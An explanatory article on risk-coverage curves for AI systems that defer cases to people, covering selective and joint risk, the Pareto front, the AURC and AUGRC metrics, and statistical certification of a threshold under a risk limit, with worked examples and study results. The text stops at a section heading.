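# Risk-coverage curves and safety–usefulness trade-offs: how an AI system's operating point is chosen

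## Coverage, risk and the curve between them

A risk-coverage curve plots how often an AI system errs on the cases it handles alone against the share of cases it handles alone. It applies to systems that can pass a case to someone else, such as a scan reader that sends doubtful images to a radiologist or a chatbot that hands a complaint to a clerk. Every such system needs a setting that determines when it acts alone. A more permissive setting leaves less work for people but usually lets more mistakes go uncaught. The phrase "safety–usefulness trade-off" describes the same choice for systems whose mistakes may be harmful acts and whose usefulness is harder to measure than the number of cases they finish.

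*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study from the data company Scale AI, shows why the choice needs more than an accuracy figure. It tested 16 AI agents on 750 audits of patient records, with questions such as whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and a percentage for its confidence, and a hospital would then have to decide which verdicts to accept and which to send to a clinician. Without human review, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 72.8% right and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. Each agent and its clinicians together had to reach a 76% success rate, confirmed by a statistical test, assuming that clinicians resolve 90% of the cases they receive. To meet that target, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases, and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. The study attributes such differences to how well the system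 picks out the cases that need a person. If an agent's confidence is a poor guide to its mistakes, clinicians spend their time on verdicts that were already right.

### Confidence, deferral and three ratios

A confidence score ranks a system's outputs from most to least trustworthy. It can be the probability a classifier gives its chosen label, a percentage a language model states, or the output of an extra component trained to spot errors. Some papers use an uncertainty score instead, which reverses the order. The system acts if the confidence score is at least a threshold, usually written τ, and otherwise defers.

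Deferral means handing a case to a person, or to a more cautious system, instead of acting on it. The literature also uses "rejection", "abstention" and "escalation", mostly for the same act. *GLiDE* (2026), a paper on a small decision model, distinguishes deferral by threshold from a model learning in training to choose "I don't know" as one of its answers. Deferral by threshold happens afterwards, and whoever calls the model can change the threshold without retraining.

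Deferring a case helps only if the receiver is better at that case. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) tested deferral from a small model to Gemma 4 31B-it. The small model was right on 92.7% of the test prompts and Gemma on 87.5%. Gemma was right where the small model was wrong on only 37 of 1,218 prompts, so even a perfect rule for choosing what to defer could raise accuracy by no more than about three percentage points.

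Three counts are enough for the remaining definitions. Let N be the number of cases, A(τ) the number the system handles itself at threshold τ, and E(τ) the number among those that it gets wrong. Then:

```
coverage(τ)       = A(τ) / N
selective risk(τ) = E(τ) / A(τ)
joint risk(τ)     = E(τ) / N
```

Coverage is the share of cases that the system handles without deferring. Selective risk is the error rate among those cases, and it is undefined when the system defers every case. Joint risk is the share of all cases that the system handles itself and gets wrong, so it equals selective risk times coverage. When some errors are worse than others, the sum of the losses replaces the error count E.

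*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) calls joint risk "generalized risk" and explains when it matters and when selective risk does. If the system has already read a patient's scan without a doctor, the patient wants to know the selective risk, P(wrong | score ≥ τ). For a scan that has not yet arrived, nobody knows whether the system will read it alone, so the chance of an undetected mistake is the joint risk, P(wrong and score ≥ τ). A system can have a high selective risk and a tiny joint risk because it rarely acts.

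Coverage also measures autonomy, as the share of cases that no person reviews. Chatrath and colleagues define the rate of human review as one minus coverage, so if every review costs the same, the cheapest setting that meets a target is the one with the highest coverage. But coverage gives trivial and grave cases the same weight. It also works best as a measure of autonomy when the system finishes its work before anyone decides whether to check it. If a person can step in halfway through a long task, the intervention changes what the system does next, and the share of cases handled alone no longer describes the arrangement well.

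### Where the curve comes from

The idea of letting a machine decline a case long predates the term "risk-coverage curve". Chow (1957) treated character recognition as a statistical decision problem and assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between the probabilities of error and rejection. NIST, the US standards institute, plotted error rate against rejection rate for digit-reading systems. A list of rejected characters gave one point on that graph, while a list of confidence values gave the whole curve because their order determines which character to reject next.

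El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, named the risk-coverage trade-off and asked which combinations of risk and coverage any method can reach for a given learning problem and amount of training data. That question can't be answered by moving a threshold. Their curve is the boundary of the reachable region. One end is ordinary machine learning, with full coverage and the lowest risk achievable there. The other end is the most coverage a system can keep without ever making an error.

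If one of the candidate rules is perfect, a system can guarantee zero risk by answering only where every rule that fits the training data agrees. With finitely many candidates, the share of cases it has to reject shrinks in proportion to one over the number of training examples. With infinitely many candidates, even for linear classifiers, there are distributions of cases on which any method that guarantees zero risk has to reject everything.

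Most later work takes one trained system and one confidence score, varies the threshold, and plots the coverage and selective risk at each value. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) does this for scientific reasoning. The resulting curve may be much worse than what a better system or a better score could achieve.

### Ten answers, by hand

Suppose a system answers ten questions. When its answers are ranked from most to least confident, those at ranks 4, 7, 9 and 10 are wrong. As the confidence threshold falls, the system keeps only its most confident answer, then its top two, and so on to all ten.

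| Coverage | Errors among answers kept | Selective risk | Joint risk | Setting that is better on both counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 20% | 0 | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 30% | 0 | 0% | 0% | none |
| 40% | 1 | 25% | 10% | 60% |
| 50% | 1 | 20% | 10% | 60% |
| 60% | 1 | 16.7% | 10% | none |
| 70% | 2 | 28.6% | 20% | 80% |
| 80% | 2 | 25% | 20% | none |
| 90% | 3 | 33.3% | 30% | none |
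| 100% | 4 | 40% | 40% | none |

(In the last column "better" means higher coverage with a selective risk that is lower or, in the first two rows, equal.)

Selective risk can fall as coverage rises, because it is an average over the answers kept and each right answer dilutes any earlier mistakes. It jumps from 0% to 25% when the fourth answer is added, falls to 20% and then 16.7% as two right answers are added, and rises again at the seventh. A mistake also adds more to selective risk when fewer answers have been kept. The one at rank 4 adds 25 points, and the one at rank 10 adds fewer than 7. Joint risk never falls, because its denominator is always ten, and it stays flat exactly where selective risk drops.

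With ten answers, much of this is luck. Larger samples give smoother curves, but a few confident mistakes can still distort the low-coverage end. Traub and colleagues show an example from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, in which four of a classifier's 446 mistakes, all made with high confidence, produced the first four peaks of the selective-risk curve, up to a coverage of about 27%. Those four photographs were ambiguous or mislabelled, so a peak at low coverage may reflect the labelling as much as the system.

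The confidence score and the answers affect the curve's shape separately. Pugnana and Ruggieri (2022), in *AUC-based Selective Classification*, state that a good score should never give an answer lower confidence than one with a larger loss. A perfect score would have put the four mistakes at ranks 7 to 10, and the system could then have answered six questions without error. At full coverage, the right-hand end of the curve, the risk is 40% however well the system ranks its answers, because four of the ten are wrong.

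### The Pareto front and the operating point

At 50% coverage the system gets 20% of its answers wrong, and at 60% it gets 16.7% wrong, so anyone who wants more coverage and less risk would choose 60% over 50%. The 60% setting dominates the 50% setting, meaning that it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The settings that no other setting dominates make up the Pareto front, which here consists of 30%, 60%, 80%, 90% and 100% coverage. Each of the first four stops just before a mistake, because adding one more correct answer raises coverage and cannot raise selective risk.

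Joint risk gives the same five settings in this example, but the two measures can disagree. If the only mistakes had been at ranks 1 and 3, 20% coverage would have a selective risk of 50%, and full coverage would dominate it with a selective risk of 20%. On joint risk, 20% coverage would stay on the front, with a risk of 10% against 20% for full coverage. Any setting on the front for selective risk is also on the front for joint risk, but the reverse is not always true.

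A system's operating point is the setting at which it runs, which corresponds to one point on the curve or front. Traub and colleagues call it the "working point". The front narrows the ten candidates to five but cannot narrow them further. In the example, going from 30% to 60% coverage gives three more answers, one of them wrong. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad a mistake is compared with having a person answer the three questions.

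Some systems offer few operating points because they report few distinct confidence values. In the clinical audits, Gemini-3.1-Pro used only 5 distinct values over 750 cases and GPT-5.4-mini used 36. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) handles such ties by having the system accept each case exactly at the cut-off with a fixed probability, which lets it reach a coverage between those of two thresholds.

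A front can involve more than one threshold and more than two objectives. A system might have one threshold for answering, another for using a tool, and a limit on retries. Each combination of values is one setting, and its results might include the error rate, the rate of harmful acts, the amount of human review and the running cost. The settings form a cloud of points rather than a line, and the front is the edge of the cloud. Adding objectives tends to put more settings on the front, because a setting can stay on it by being better than the others on just one objective. Chatrath and colleagues use three objectives: reliability, cost and, optionally, a limit on severe losses. They look for the cheapest oversight policy that meets the requirements on the other two. If no policy in the class under test meets them, the agent has no acceptable operating point for that job.

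### The cases behind the numbers

Coverage can be measured without labels by counting how many scores clear a threshold, but measuring risk requires labelled cases. These usually come from a calibration set, which is kept out of training and used to choose or certify a setting. Training cases are unsuitable because the system has already learned from their answers, so its error rate on them will usually be lower than on new cases.

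Any result from a calibration set assumes that its cases resemble future ones. Formally, calibration and future cases are independent draws from the same distribution. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) defines its sample this way, as do most of the papers above. The assumption can fail in ordinary ways, such as when ten runs of the same case are counted as ten independent cases. Several audits of one patient tend to go right or wrong together, so Chatrath and colleagues require the statistics to treat such clusters as units. They also require a fresh evaluation when the agent, its tools or the population changes materially.

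Choosing a setting adds a bias even when the assumption holds. Anyone who picks the 60% setting in the ten-answer example for its 16.7% risk is partly selecting for luck, since one more mistake among those six answers would have doubled the risk. Chatrath and colleagues randomly split their 750 audits, using 375 to choose each threshold and the other 375 to test it, with no retuning allowed afterwards. A random split guards against this kind of luck, but not against next year's patients being different from those in the 750 audits.

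Even a trusted risk-coverage curve doesn't determine which point to operate at, and the literature handles this choice in four ways. The first is to compare whole curves by the area under them, which ranks systems across all thresholds without choosing one. The second is to fix a risk limit in advance and certify a threshold that meets it. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Geifman and El-Yaniv let the user set a risk level that the system then stays within with high probability. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) treats finding the threshold with the most coverage under such a limit as the central calibration problem. The third is to certify the whole curve at once, so that a person can see the trade-off before choosing a limit. The fourth and oldest, Chow's, is to assign penalties to errors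 and referrals and minimize the total. Franc and colleagues prove that, if the true probabilities are known, penalties, a risk limit and a coverage target all lead to the same kind of rule, which accepts the cases with the lowest expected loss up to a cut-off. They differ in which number a person must supply to set that cut-off.

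## Comparing systems by the area under the curve

People who develop a confidence score rarely know the threshold at which others will use it. One hospital might have an AI system read 40% of its scans, and another 90%. If a paper reports selective risk only at 70% coverage, its ranking of methods may not hold at either hospital. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) avoids choosing a single coverage by averaging selective risk over all of them. Traub and colleagues compare this to ordinary classification, where researchers report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which measures how well scores separate two classes. They do so because the detection rate at a single false-alarm rate can give a misleading picture of a classifier's general ability.

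Accuracy can't be used for this comparison because it ignores the confidence scores. Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, trained two small image models to tell normal from abnormal cervical cells, using 917 images. They compared the better model with an ensemble that averages the probabilities of both. The single model's accuracy was 96.6% and the ensemble's was 97.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The ensemble's AURC was half as large, 0.0022 against 0.0045, and it was lower in each of the five parts into which they split the test data. Taking cases in order of confidence, the ensemble could handle 72.8% before its first mistake, while the single model made its first mistake just after 18.3%. Each of those percentages depends on a single mistake, so they could easily change with different test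 images, but a laboratory that looked only at accuracy would have seen almost no difference between the two systems.

### An average of selective risks

AURC is the average of the selective risks calculated after each answer, with the answers ranked from most to least confident. In the ten-answer example, the selective risks add up to 1.886, so AURC is 0.189. Lower is better. If the confidence scores were unrelated to the mistakes, the selective risk would be about 40% at every coverage, and AURC would be about 0.4.

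Franc and colleagues describe AURC as the mean of the selective risks at evenly spaced coverages. This is the expected selective risk if coverage is drawn uniformly at random. Operators don't choose coverage this way, but the uniform draw represents not knowing who will use the system. It gives 10% coverage the same weight as 90%.

Papers also differ in how they measure the area. *Knowing When Not to Answer* joins the points with straight lines and takes the area underneath. Albzour and Lam do the same, then divide the area by the width of the coverage range. On the ten answers, these methods give 0.169 and 0.187. The differences shrink with thousands of cases, but they are a reason to check the method before comparing AURC values from two papers.

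### Why a confident mistake weighs more

The mistake at rank 4 is among the answers kept at 40% coverage and at every higher level. It adds 1/4 to the selective risk at 40% coverage, 1/5 at 50%, and so on down to 1/10 at full coverage, which comes to 1.096. The mistakes at ranks 7, 9 and 10 contribute 0.479, 0.211 and 0.1 in the same way. The total is again 1.886, and dividing by 10 gives the AURC. A mistake at rank 1 would have contributed 2.929, about 29 times as much as one at rank 10.

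Zhou and colleagues derive the general form of this sum for the whole population of cases:

```
AURC = E[ −ln(1 − G) · loss ]
```

Here G is the percentile of a case's confidence score, meaning the share of all cases that score no higher. A case at percentile G is kept at every coverage from 1 − G to 1. At coverage c it has a weight of 1/c, because the average is taken over only that share of the cases. Its total weight in AURC is the integral of 1/c from 1 − G to 1, which is −ln(1 − G). This weight averages 1 over all cases, so AURC is the ordinary error rate reweighted towards confident mistakes. The weight is 0.69 at the median score, 2.3 at the 90th percentile and 4.6 at the 99th, and it has no upper limit.

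This makes the confident end both the most important part of the curve and the hardest to estimate. Zhou and colleagues show that, with n labelled cases, the expected squared error in a case's estimated weight is roughly G / (n(1 − G) + 1). For 1,000 cases, that is 0.001 at the median, 0.09 at the 99th percentile and 0.5 at the 99.9th. They also prove that the estimate of AURC converges to the true value at a rate of √(ln(n)/n) if the squared loss has a finite average. (The paper's abstract prints the n outside the root, which would mean much faster convergence, but the proof and the conclusion have it inside.) The rate for AURC is only slightly slower than the 1/√n of a plain error rate. Going from 1,000 to 4,000 cases cuts √(ln(n)/n) by about 45% and 1/√n by 50%.

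Their experiments agree with the theory. They split test sets into random batches of 8 to 1,024 cases and compared each batch's estimate with the AURC of the full test set. The usual estimator, the average computed above, came closer as the batches grew. So did a variant that replaces G with each case's rank divided by n + 1 and gives slightly lower values. A simpler approximation by Franc and colleagues, called SELE, stayed too low, and doubling it tended to give values that were too high.

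The area also depends on how researchers combine test data. Albzour and Lam report an area of 0.0045 for the single model and 0.0022 for the ensemble, each averaged over the five parts of their data. When they pooled all 917 predictions into one ranking, the single model's area rose to 0.0072 and the ensemble's fell to 0.0020. They had rescaled the confidence scores separately in each part, so the pooled ranking mixes scores that are not on the same scale. The ensemble has the smaller area either way, by a factor of about two with averaging and three and a half with pooling.

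### Taking accuracy out of the area

AURC depends on both how many answers are wrong and how well the system ranks them. Comparing confidence scores across different classifiers requires separating these two effects. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, who introduced AURC, proposed excess AURC for this purpose. It is the system's AURC minus the AURC that the same answers would have under a perfect ranking. In the ten-answer example, a perfect ranking puts the four mistakes last and has an AURC of 0.113, so the excess is 0.076.

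Subtracting the AURC of perfect scores doesn't fully remove the effect of accuracy, as Traub and colleagues report from several earlier studies. With plenty of data, a system that is wrong 40% of the time has an AURC of 0.400 under random confidence scores and 0.094 under perfect ones, an excess of 0.306. A system that is wrong 10% of the time has 0.100 and 0.005, an excess of 0.095. The less accurate system's excess is about three times as large, even though random scores are equally useless for both.

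Cattelan and Silva's normalized AURC deals with this by dividing the excess by the gap in AURC between random and perfect ranking. Both noisy systems then score 1, and a perfect ranking scores 0. The ten-answer system scores 0.26, so its ranking is about three quarters of the way from random to perfect. But for a fixed set of answers, normalized AURC only shifts and rescales AURC, so it puts competing confidence scores in the same order and still gives confident mistakes a large weight.

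### The critique by Traub and colleagues

Traub and colleagues think the fault lies deeper, in the use of selective risk for an average over thresholds. Selective risk describes only accepted cases, and each threshold accepts a different group, so the average runs over risks for different groups of people. They set out five requirements for any measure that covers all thresholds:

1. It responds both to the classifier's accuracy and to how well the confidence score ranks its mistakes.
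2. If one of those improves and the other stays the same, the measure improves.
3. The ranking part has a plain interpretation, based on how far the ranking is from the best one.
4. It works with any confidence score, including one from a separate component.
5. It works with error measures other than simple right or wrong.

They find that AURC fails the second and third. Their replacement, AUGRC, is the area under the curve of joint risk against coverage, in other words the average share of all cases that the system handles alone and gets wrong. For right-or-wrong errors it has a closed form:

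```
AUGRC = (1 − AUROC_f) · acc · (1 − acc) + ½ (1 − acc)²
```

In this formula acc is the accuracy, and AUROC_f is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The ten answers contain 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and in four of them the wrong answer is the more confident. That makes AUROC_f 5/6. The first term is then 1/6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.04, the second is ½ × 0.4² = 0.08, and AUGRC is 0.12. The second term is what remains even when the ranking is perfect, and the first is the cost of ranking badly. Random scores would give 0.2. (A plain average of the ten joint risks is 0.14. The formula matches the area under straight lines drawn from zero.)

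AUGRC is also the probability that, when two cases are drawn at random, the first is a mistake and has the higher confidence. It can therefore never exceed ½. Traub and colleagues let either case be the higher-confidence mistake, which doubles the probability.

AUGRC divides by the total number of cases, while AURC divides by the number the system keeps. A mistake therefore adds the same amount to joint risk at every coverage where the system keeps it, so its weight is G in AUGRC, compared with −ln(1 − G) in AURC. A mistake at the 99th percentile of confidence counts about twice as much as the average mistake in AUGRC and 4.6 times as much in AURC.

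To test whether this matters in practice, Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six image data sets by both measures. The top three changed on five of the six. They repeated the ranking on 500 random resamples of each test set, and statistical tests showed that each measure gave a stable order, so the disagreement comes from the measures and not from chance. In the CIFAR-10 example, where four ambiguous or mislabelled photographs caused the early peaks, the classifier with those peaks had the worse AURC even though it was more accurate than its rival and ranked its mistakes better. The benchmark shows that the choice of measure can decide which method ranks first, but not which method a particular user should prefer, since that depends on how much harm a confident mistake would do them.

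### Two curves that cross

Two invented systems each answer ten questions. System A makes three mistakes, at confidence ranks 1, 9 and 10, and System B makes four, at ranks 4, 5, 6 and 10. A is more accurate (70% against 60%) and ranks its answers slightly better (an AUROC_f of 0.667 against 0.625).

| Coverage | Selective risk of A | Selective risk of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 0% |
| 30% | 33.3% | 0% |
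| 40% | 25% | 25% |
| 50% | 20% | 40% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 30% | 40% |

B has the better AURC, 0.269 against 0.324, although it is worse on both accuracy and ranking. This violates the second requirement of Traub and colleagues, who give a similar example with 20 predictions. A has the better AUGRC, 0.115 against 0.170. A's mistake at rank 1 contributes 0.293 of its 0.324 AURC, so that one answer almost entirely determines the AURC comparison.

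Whether that is a flaw depends on how the system will be used. If it will act alone only when it is most confident, a mistake at rank 1 is the worst kind, because no usable threshold will catch it. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives this reason for keeping the heavy weight. Confident answers stay in the accepted set longest as the threshold rises, and high-stakes uses usually need the low-risk end of the curve, where coverage is low. For an operator who wants 30% coverage, B is the better system even though AUGRC ranks A higher, because at that coverage B makes no mistakes and A gets a third of its answers wrong.

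That reply holds only if the confident mistakes are real. In a test set of 10,000 cases, the most confident mistake can weigh as much in AURC as 14 mistakes at the median score. If its label is wrong and the system was right, AURC penalizes a correct answer more heavily than any real mistake. This is a reason for a safety user to check the labels of the few most confident mistakes by hand before trusting an AURC comparison, but not a reason to ignore confident mistakes.

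Anyone who knows the coverage they will use has less need for either area. At 80% coverage B, the system with the better AURC, makes three times as many mistakes as A. Real models can show the same kind of reversal. *Knowing When Not to Answer* tested six language models on biomedical questions and found an AURC of 0.429 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.444 for DeepSeek's chat model. At 80% coverage, Llama was wrong on 61.9% of the questions it answered and DeepSeek on 59.0%. DeepSeek also had a lower error rate at 90% and 100%, so Llama's advantage must come from lower coverages. On a second task, checking scientific claims, Flan-T5-large had the worst AURC of the six and the lowest risk at 80% coverage. The margins on that task were about one percentage point or less, which could easily be noise.

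Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC for cases where some range of coverage is clearly irrelevant. The same approach works for AURC. Selective risk averaged over 70% to 100% coverage is 19.8% for A and 38.4% for B, which ranks A first, as a user in that range would want. But someone has to choose the range, which is already a step toward choosing an operating point.

Both areas count all kinds of mistake equally unless the loss weights them differently. Albzour and Lam's ensemble made fewer mistakes than the single model, 25 against 31, but it passed 14 abnormal cells as normal, while the single model passed 10. In cervical screening that is the more harmful mistake, because the woman leaves the programme with an undetected abnormality. Albzour and Lam note that their AURC counts both kinds equally and that risk defined by clinical harm would be a better measure, but they did not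 compute it. Their data set also has nearly three abnormal images for every normal one, whereas most images in real screening are normal.

### Training a system to improve its area

Recent work also uses these areas as a training target. Zhou and colleagues took already trained image classifiers and trained them for another 30 rounds with their AURC estimate as the loss, which multiplies each image's usual training loss by the AURC weight for its confidence rank. For ResNet18, a standard network, AURC on the CIFAR-10 test set was 0.0447 after this training, compared with 0.0497 after the same training with the usual, unweighted loss. On CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 classes, most of the gains were between 2% and 4%. SELE worked about as well as a training target on CIFAR-10, even though it is a poor estimate of AURC.

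Three of the four researchers behind that weight formula have since limited the weight. In *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration*, Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2026) argue that AURC gives extremely large weights to very confident answers, even though the order among those answers usually means little. Their loss lets the weight rise with confidence up to a threshold and holds it constant above that. They judged it by calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Across ten combinations of network and data set, the capped loss had a lower calibration error than plain AURC in nine and tied in the tenth. For a ResNet50 network on CIFAR-100, the error was 2.4%, against 8.4% with plain AURC and 7.2% with the usual loss. Accuracy sometimes fell, as on CIFAR-10, where a ResNet50 reached 92.5% with the capped loss and 94.5% with the usual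 loss. The result supports Traub and colleagues' criticism of extreme weights only indirectly, because calibration is a different property from ranking.

Luo and colleagues base their method on the distinction between calibration and ranking. Adding 10 points to every confidence score ruins the calibration but doesn't change the ranking, so the AURC stays the same. They trained language models by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each answer. The reward was the AURC weight for the answer's confidence rank, positive if the answer was right and negative if it was wrong. Plain AURC would have given no reward for right answers, so the model would have had no reason to be surer of a right answer than of a lucky guess. They computed the ranks within batches of 1,536 answers because ranking the whole data set at every step would be too slow.

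They compared this with two other rewards for a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, trained on questions that require combining several facts:

| Training reward | AURC | Accuracy at 10% coverage | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.60 | 46.0% | 0.57 |
| Correctness only | 0.56 | 45.5% | 0.56 |
| Correctness and calibration | 0.51 | 53.5% | 0.05 |
| AURC weight | 0.44 | 66.0% | 0.24 |

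The model trained for calibration gave by far the best-calibrated confidence percentages but ranked its answers worse than the model trained on AURC. At full coverage the three trained models made similar numbers of mistakes, so most of the AURC-trained model's advantage comes from ranking. On questions that all three got right or all three got wrong, it was on average 37 points more confident in the right answers than in the wrong ones. The gap was 6 points with the calibration reward and 2 with the correctness reward. The advantage in AURC was smaller in training on mathematics, where the AURC, calibration and correctness rewards gave AURCs of 0.24, 0.26 and 0.28.

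Luo and colleagues then tested the models on medical exam questions that none of them had trained on, with a target of 75% accuracy among the questions answered. When they answered everything, the models were right 57% to 59% of the time. For each model, the researchers picked a threshold on 1,272 questions and tested it on another 1,273. The model trained on correctness alone did not reach the target at any threshold. The calibration-trained model reached it on the first set, but on the second it answered 18 questions (1.4%) and got 13 right (72.2%). The AURC-trained model answered 38 questions (3.0%) on the second set and got 30 right (78.9%). These are too few answers to be sure whether either model's accuracy is above or below 75%.

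An operator with that target would send 97% of the questions to a person. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a better AURC does not guarantee more coverage at any particular risk. When the acceptable risk is known in advance, they suggest training the model to maximize coverage at that risk instead.

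## Fixing a risk limit in advance and certifying one threshold

An operator who already knows what error rate is acceptable needs only one threshold that respects that limit, not an average over thresholds. A hospital might promise that at most 5% of the scans its system reads alone will be wrong, then run the system at the highest coverage that keeps the promise. Anyone with labelled scans can check whether the promise holds. Because the hospital sets the limit before it sees any results, it can't relax the limit to 7% when the system turns out worse than hoped.

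Setting a risk limit can also be easier than deciding how much worse a mistake is than an abstention. Geifman and El-Yaniv chose limits for this reason, giving the example of a car's autopilot, where someone would otherwise have to weigh a wrong decision against handing control back to the driver. The guarantee also holds for a poor system, though such a system handles fewer cases alone.

### Why the measured risk is not enough

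Choosing the highest-coverage threshold whose measured selective risk on a calibration set is 5% or less can select one whose true risk is above 5%. For example, a threshold that accepts 300 calibration cases and has a true risk of 6% will produce 15 or fewer errors, and so appear acceptable, about 28% of the time.

Searching over many thresholds makes this worse, because the search partly favors thresholds whose measured risk is low by chance. The chosen threshold usually has a measured risk just under the limit, so an operator who promised a true risk of at most 5% would break that promise roughly half the time, though often by a small amount.

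*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports a lower failure rate for language models. Thresholds chosen without a statistical test exceeded their risk limits in 7.5% to 12.5% of settings. But the threshold rules that kept errors low did so by deferring 85% to 87% of cases, so their coverage was far below the highest available.

### Testing whether the risk is too high

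The repair is to require a margin below the limit and let a statistical test set its size. The test starts from the hypothesis that the threshold's true risk exceeds α. The p-value is the chance of seeing so few errors if the true risk were exactly α. For n accepted calibration cases with E errors among them, it is a sum of binomial probabilities:

```
p = P(Bin(n, α) ≤ E) = Σ (j = 0 to E)  C(n, j) · α^j · (1 − α)^(n − j)
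```

If p is at most δ, the operator rejects the hypothesis and certifies the threshold. A threshold whose true risk is above α passes with probability at most δ.

With 300 accepted cases and α = 5%, a threshold exactly at the limit would produce 15 errors on average.

| Errors among 300 accepted cases | Measured risk | p-value | Certified at δ = 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.7% | 3.4% | yes |
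| 9 | 3.0% | 6.5% | yes |
| 10 | 3.3% | 11.2% | no |
| 15 | 5.0% | 56.8% | no |

So certifying a 5% risk limit requires a measured risk of 3% or less. The threshold with a true risk of 6% now passes about 1.3% of the time instead of 28%.

Because of the margin, a threshold that respects the limit can still fail the test. One with a true risk of 4% passes only 24% of the time, so a failed test is poor evidence that a system is unsafe. More labelled cases shrink the margin, and with 3,000 accepted cases a measured risk of about 4.5% is low enough to pass. Even with no errors, certifying a 5% limit at δ = 10% takes at least 45 accepted cases, and certifying a 1% limit takes 230. The ten-answer example is too small to certify even a 20% limit, which needs 11 accepted answers without an error.

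### Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm

A single test is enough for a threshold that someone fixed beforehand. An operator looking for the highest coverage has to try several, and every extra test is another chance for a bad threshold to pass. Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 algorithm, "selection with guaranteed risk", keeps the number of tests small with a binary search:

1. Sort the m calibration cases by confidence.
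2. Use the middle case's confidence as the threshold, and count the accepted cases and the errors among them.
3. Compute an upper bound on the true selective risk. This is the risk at which so few errors would have probability δ/k, where k is log₂ m rounded up.
4. If the bound is below the limit, try a lower threshold, halfway through the remaining cases. Otherwise try a higher one.
5. After k steps, report the last threshold and its bound.

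The bound in step 3 comes from inverting the binomial test, so it falls below α exactly when the p-value at α falls below δ/k. With 1,000 calibration cases the search takes ten steps, so at δ = 10% each test has to pass at the 1% level. A threshold that accepts 300 cases can then have at most six errors, instead of the nine it could have with a single test at 10%.

The paper's theorem states that all k bounds hold at once, except with probability at most δ, because k failure probabilities of δ/k add up to at most δ. This argument treats the thresholds as fixed in advance, although each one depends on the result before it. If the true risk rises steadily with coverage, a bad threshold can pass only along one path of the search, and dividing by k is enough. If the risk-coverage curve has bumps, dividing by k is not guaranteed to be enough. The guarantee applies to the bound the algorithm reports,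 so a user has to check that this bound is below the risk limit. Geifman and El-Yaniv warn that the bound can be far from the limit if the confidence scores rank predictions badly.

"Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks" (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) is best known for its result on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Geifman and El-Yaniv calibrated on about 25,000 photographs and tested on another 25,000. They counted an answer as right if the true category was among the network's five best guesses. They set a 2% limit on the error rate among answered photographs, with at most a 0.1% chance (δ) that the true rate would exceed it. A ResNet-50 network answered about 59% of the test photographs and got 1.89% of those wrong. The abstract presents this as a 2% error "guaranteed with probability 99.9%".

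The paper's figures don't support its stated 99.9% confidence. About 14,800 calibration photographs cleared the threshold, and the network misclassified 1.81% of them, roughly 269. If the true risk were 2%, a count that low would occur about 5% of the time. With 15 steps, the algorithm's formula requires that probability to be below 0.007%, which would have required an error rate of about 1.6% or less. Several other rows in the paper's tables fall short in the same way. The true risk may well be below 2%, since the error rate on the test half was 1.89%, but the evidence is much weaker than the stated confidence.

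### Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021; published in the *Annals of Applied Statistics* in 2025) turned the search into a general procedure. The operator first writes down a grid of settings without looking at the calibration data. Each setting gets its own hypothesis, "the risk here exceeds α", and a p-value. For selective risk this is the binomial p-value above, and the paper gives a more general formula for losses between 0 and 1. A multiple-testing rule then decides which settings to certify, while keeping the chance of certifying any setting whose risk exceeds α to at most δ.

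The simplest such rule is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of settings. It works for any grid but gets expensive as the grid grows:

| Procedure | Level each test must pass | Errors allowed among 300 accepted cases (α = 5%, δ = 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| No test, measured risk only | none | 15 |
| One threshold fixed in advance | 10% | 9 |
| Fixed-sequence testing | 10% | 9 |
| Binary search with ten steps | 1% | 6 |
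| Bonferroni, 20 settings | 0.5% | 5 |
| Bonferroni, 1,001 settings | 0.01% | 2 |

Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing δ among the settings. The operator orders the settings in advance, usually from most to least cautious, tests each at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. The procedure can certify a bad setting only if it certifies the first bad one in the sequence, which happens with probability at most δ. Tests after that one don't increase the probability of certifying a bad setting, because they run only if that mistake has already happened.

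The testing order matters a great deal in practice. The most cautious thresholds accept few cases, and a threshold that accepts fewer than 45 can't pass at α = 5% and δ = 10%, so a sequence that starts with such a threshold stops at once. In an ImageNet example with 1,001 thresholds, 5,000 calibration photographs and a limit of 15%, Angelopoulos and colleagues excluded thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 photographs. A few confident mistakes can also end the search early. For curves like that, they offer a version that splits δ among several starting points.

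Whichever rule the operator uses, all certified settings simultaneously meet the limit with probability at least 1 − δ. The operator can therefore pick the one with the highest coverage without further correction. The guarantee holds even if risk doesn't rise with coverage. If there are several limits, a setting must pass a test for each.

### For this calibration set, or on average

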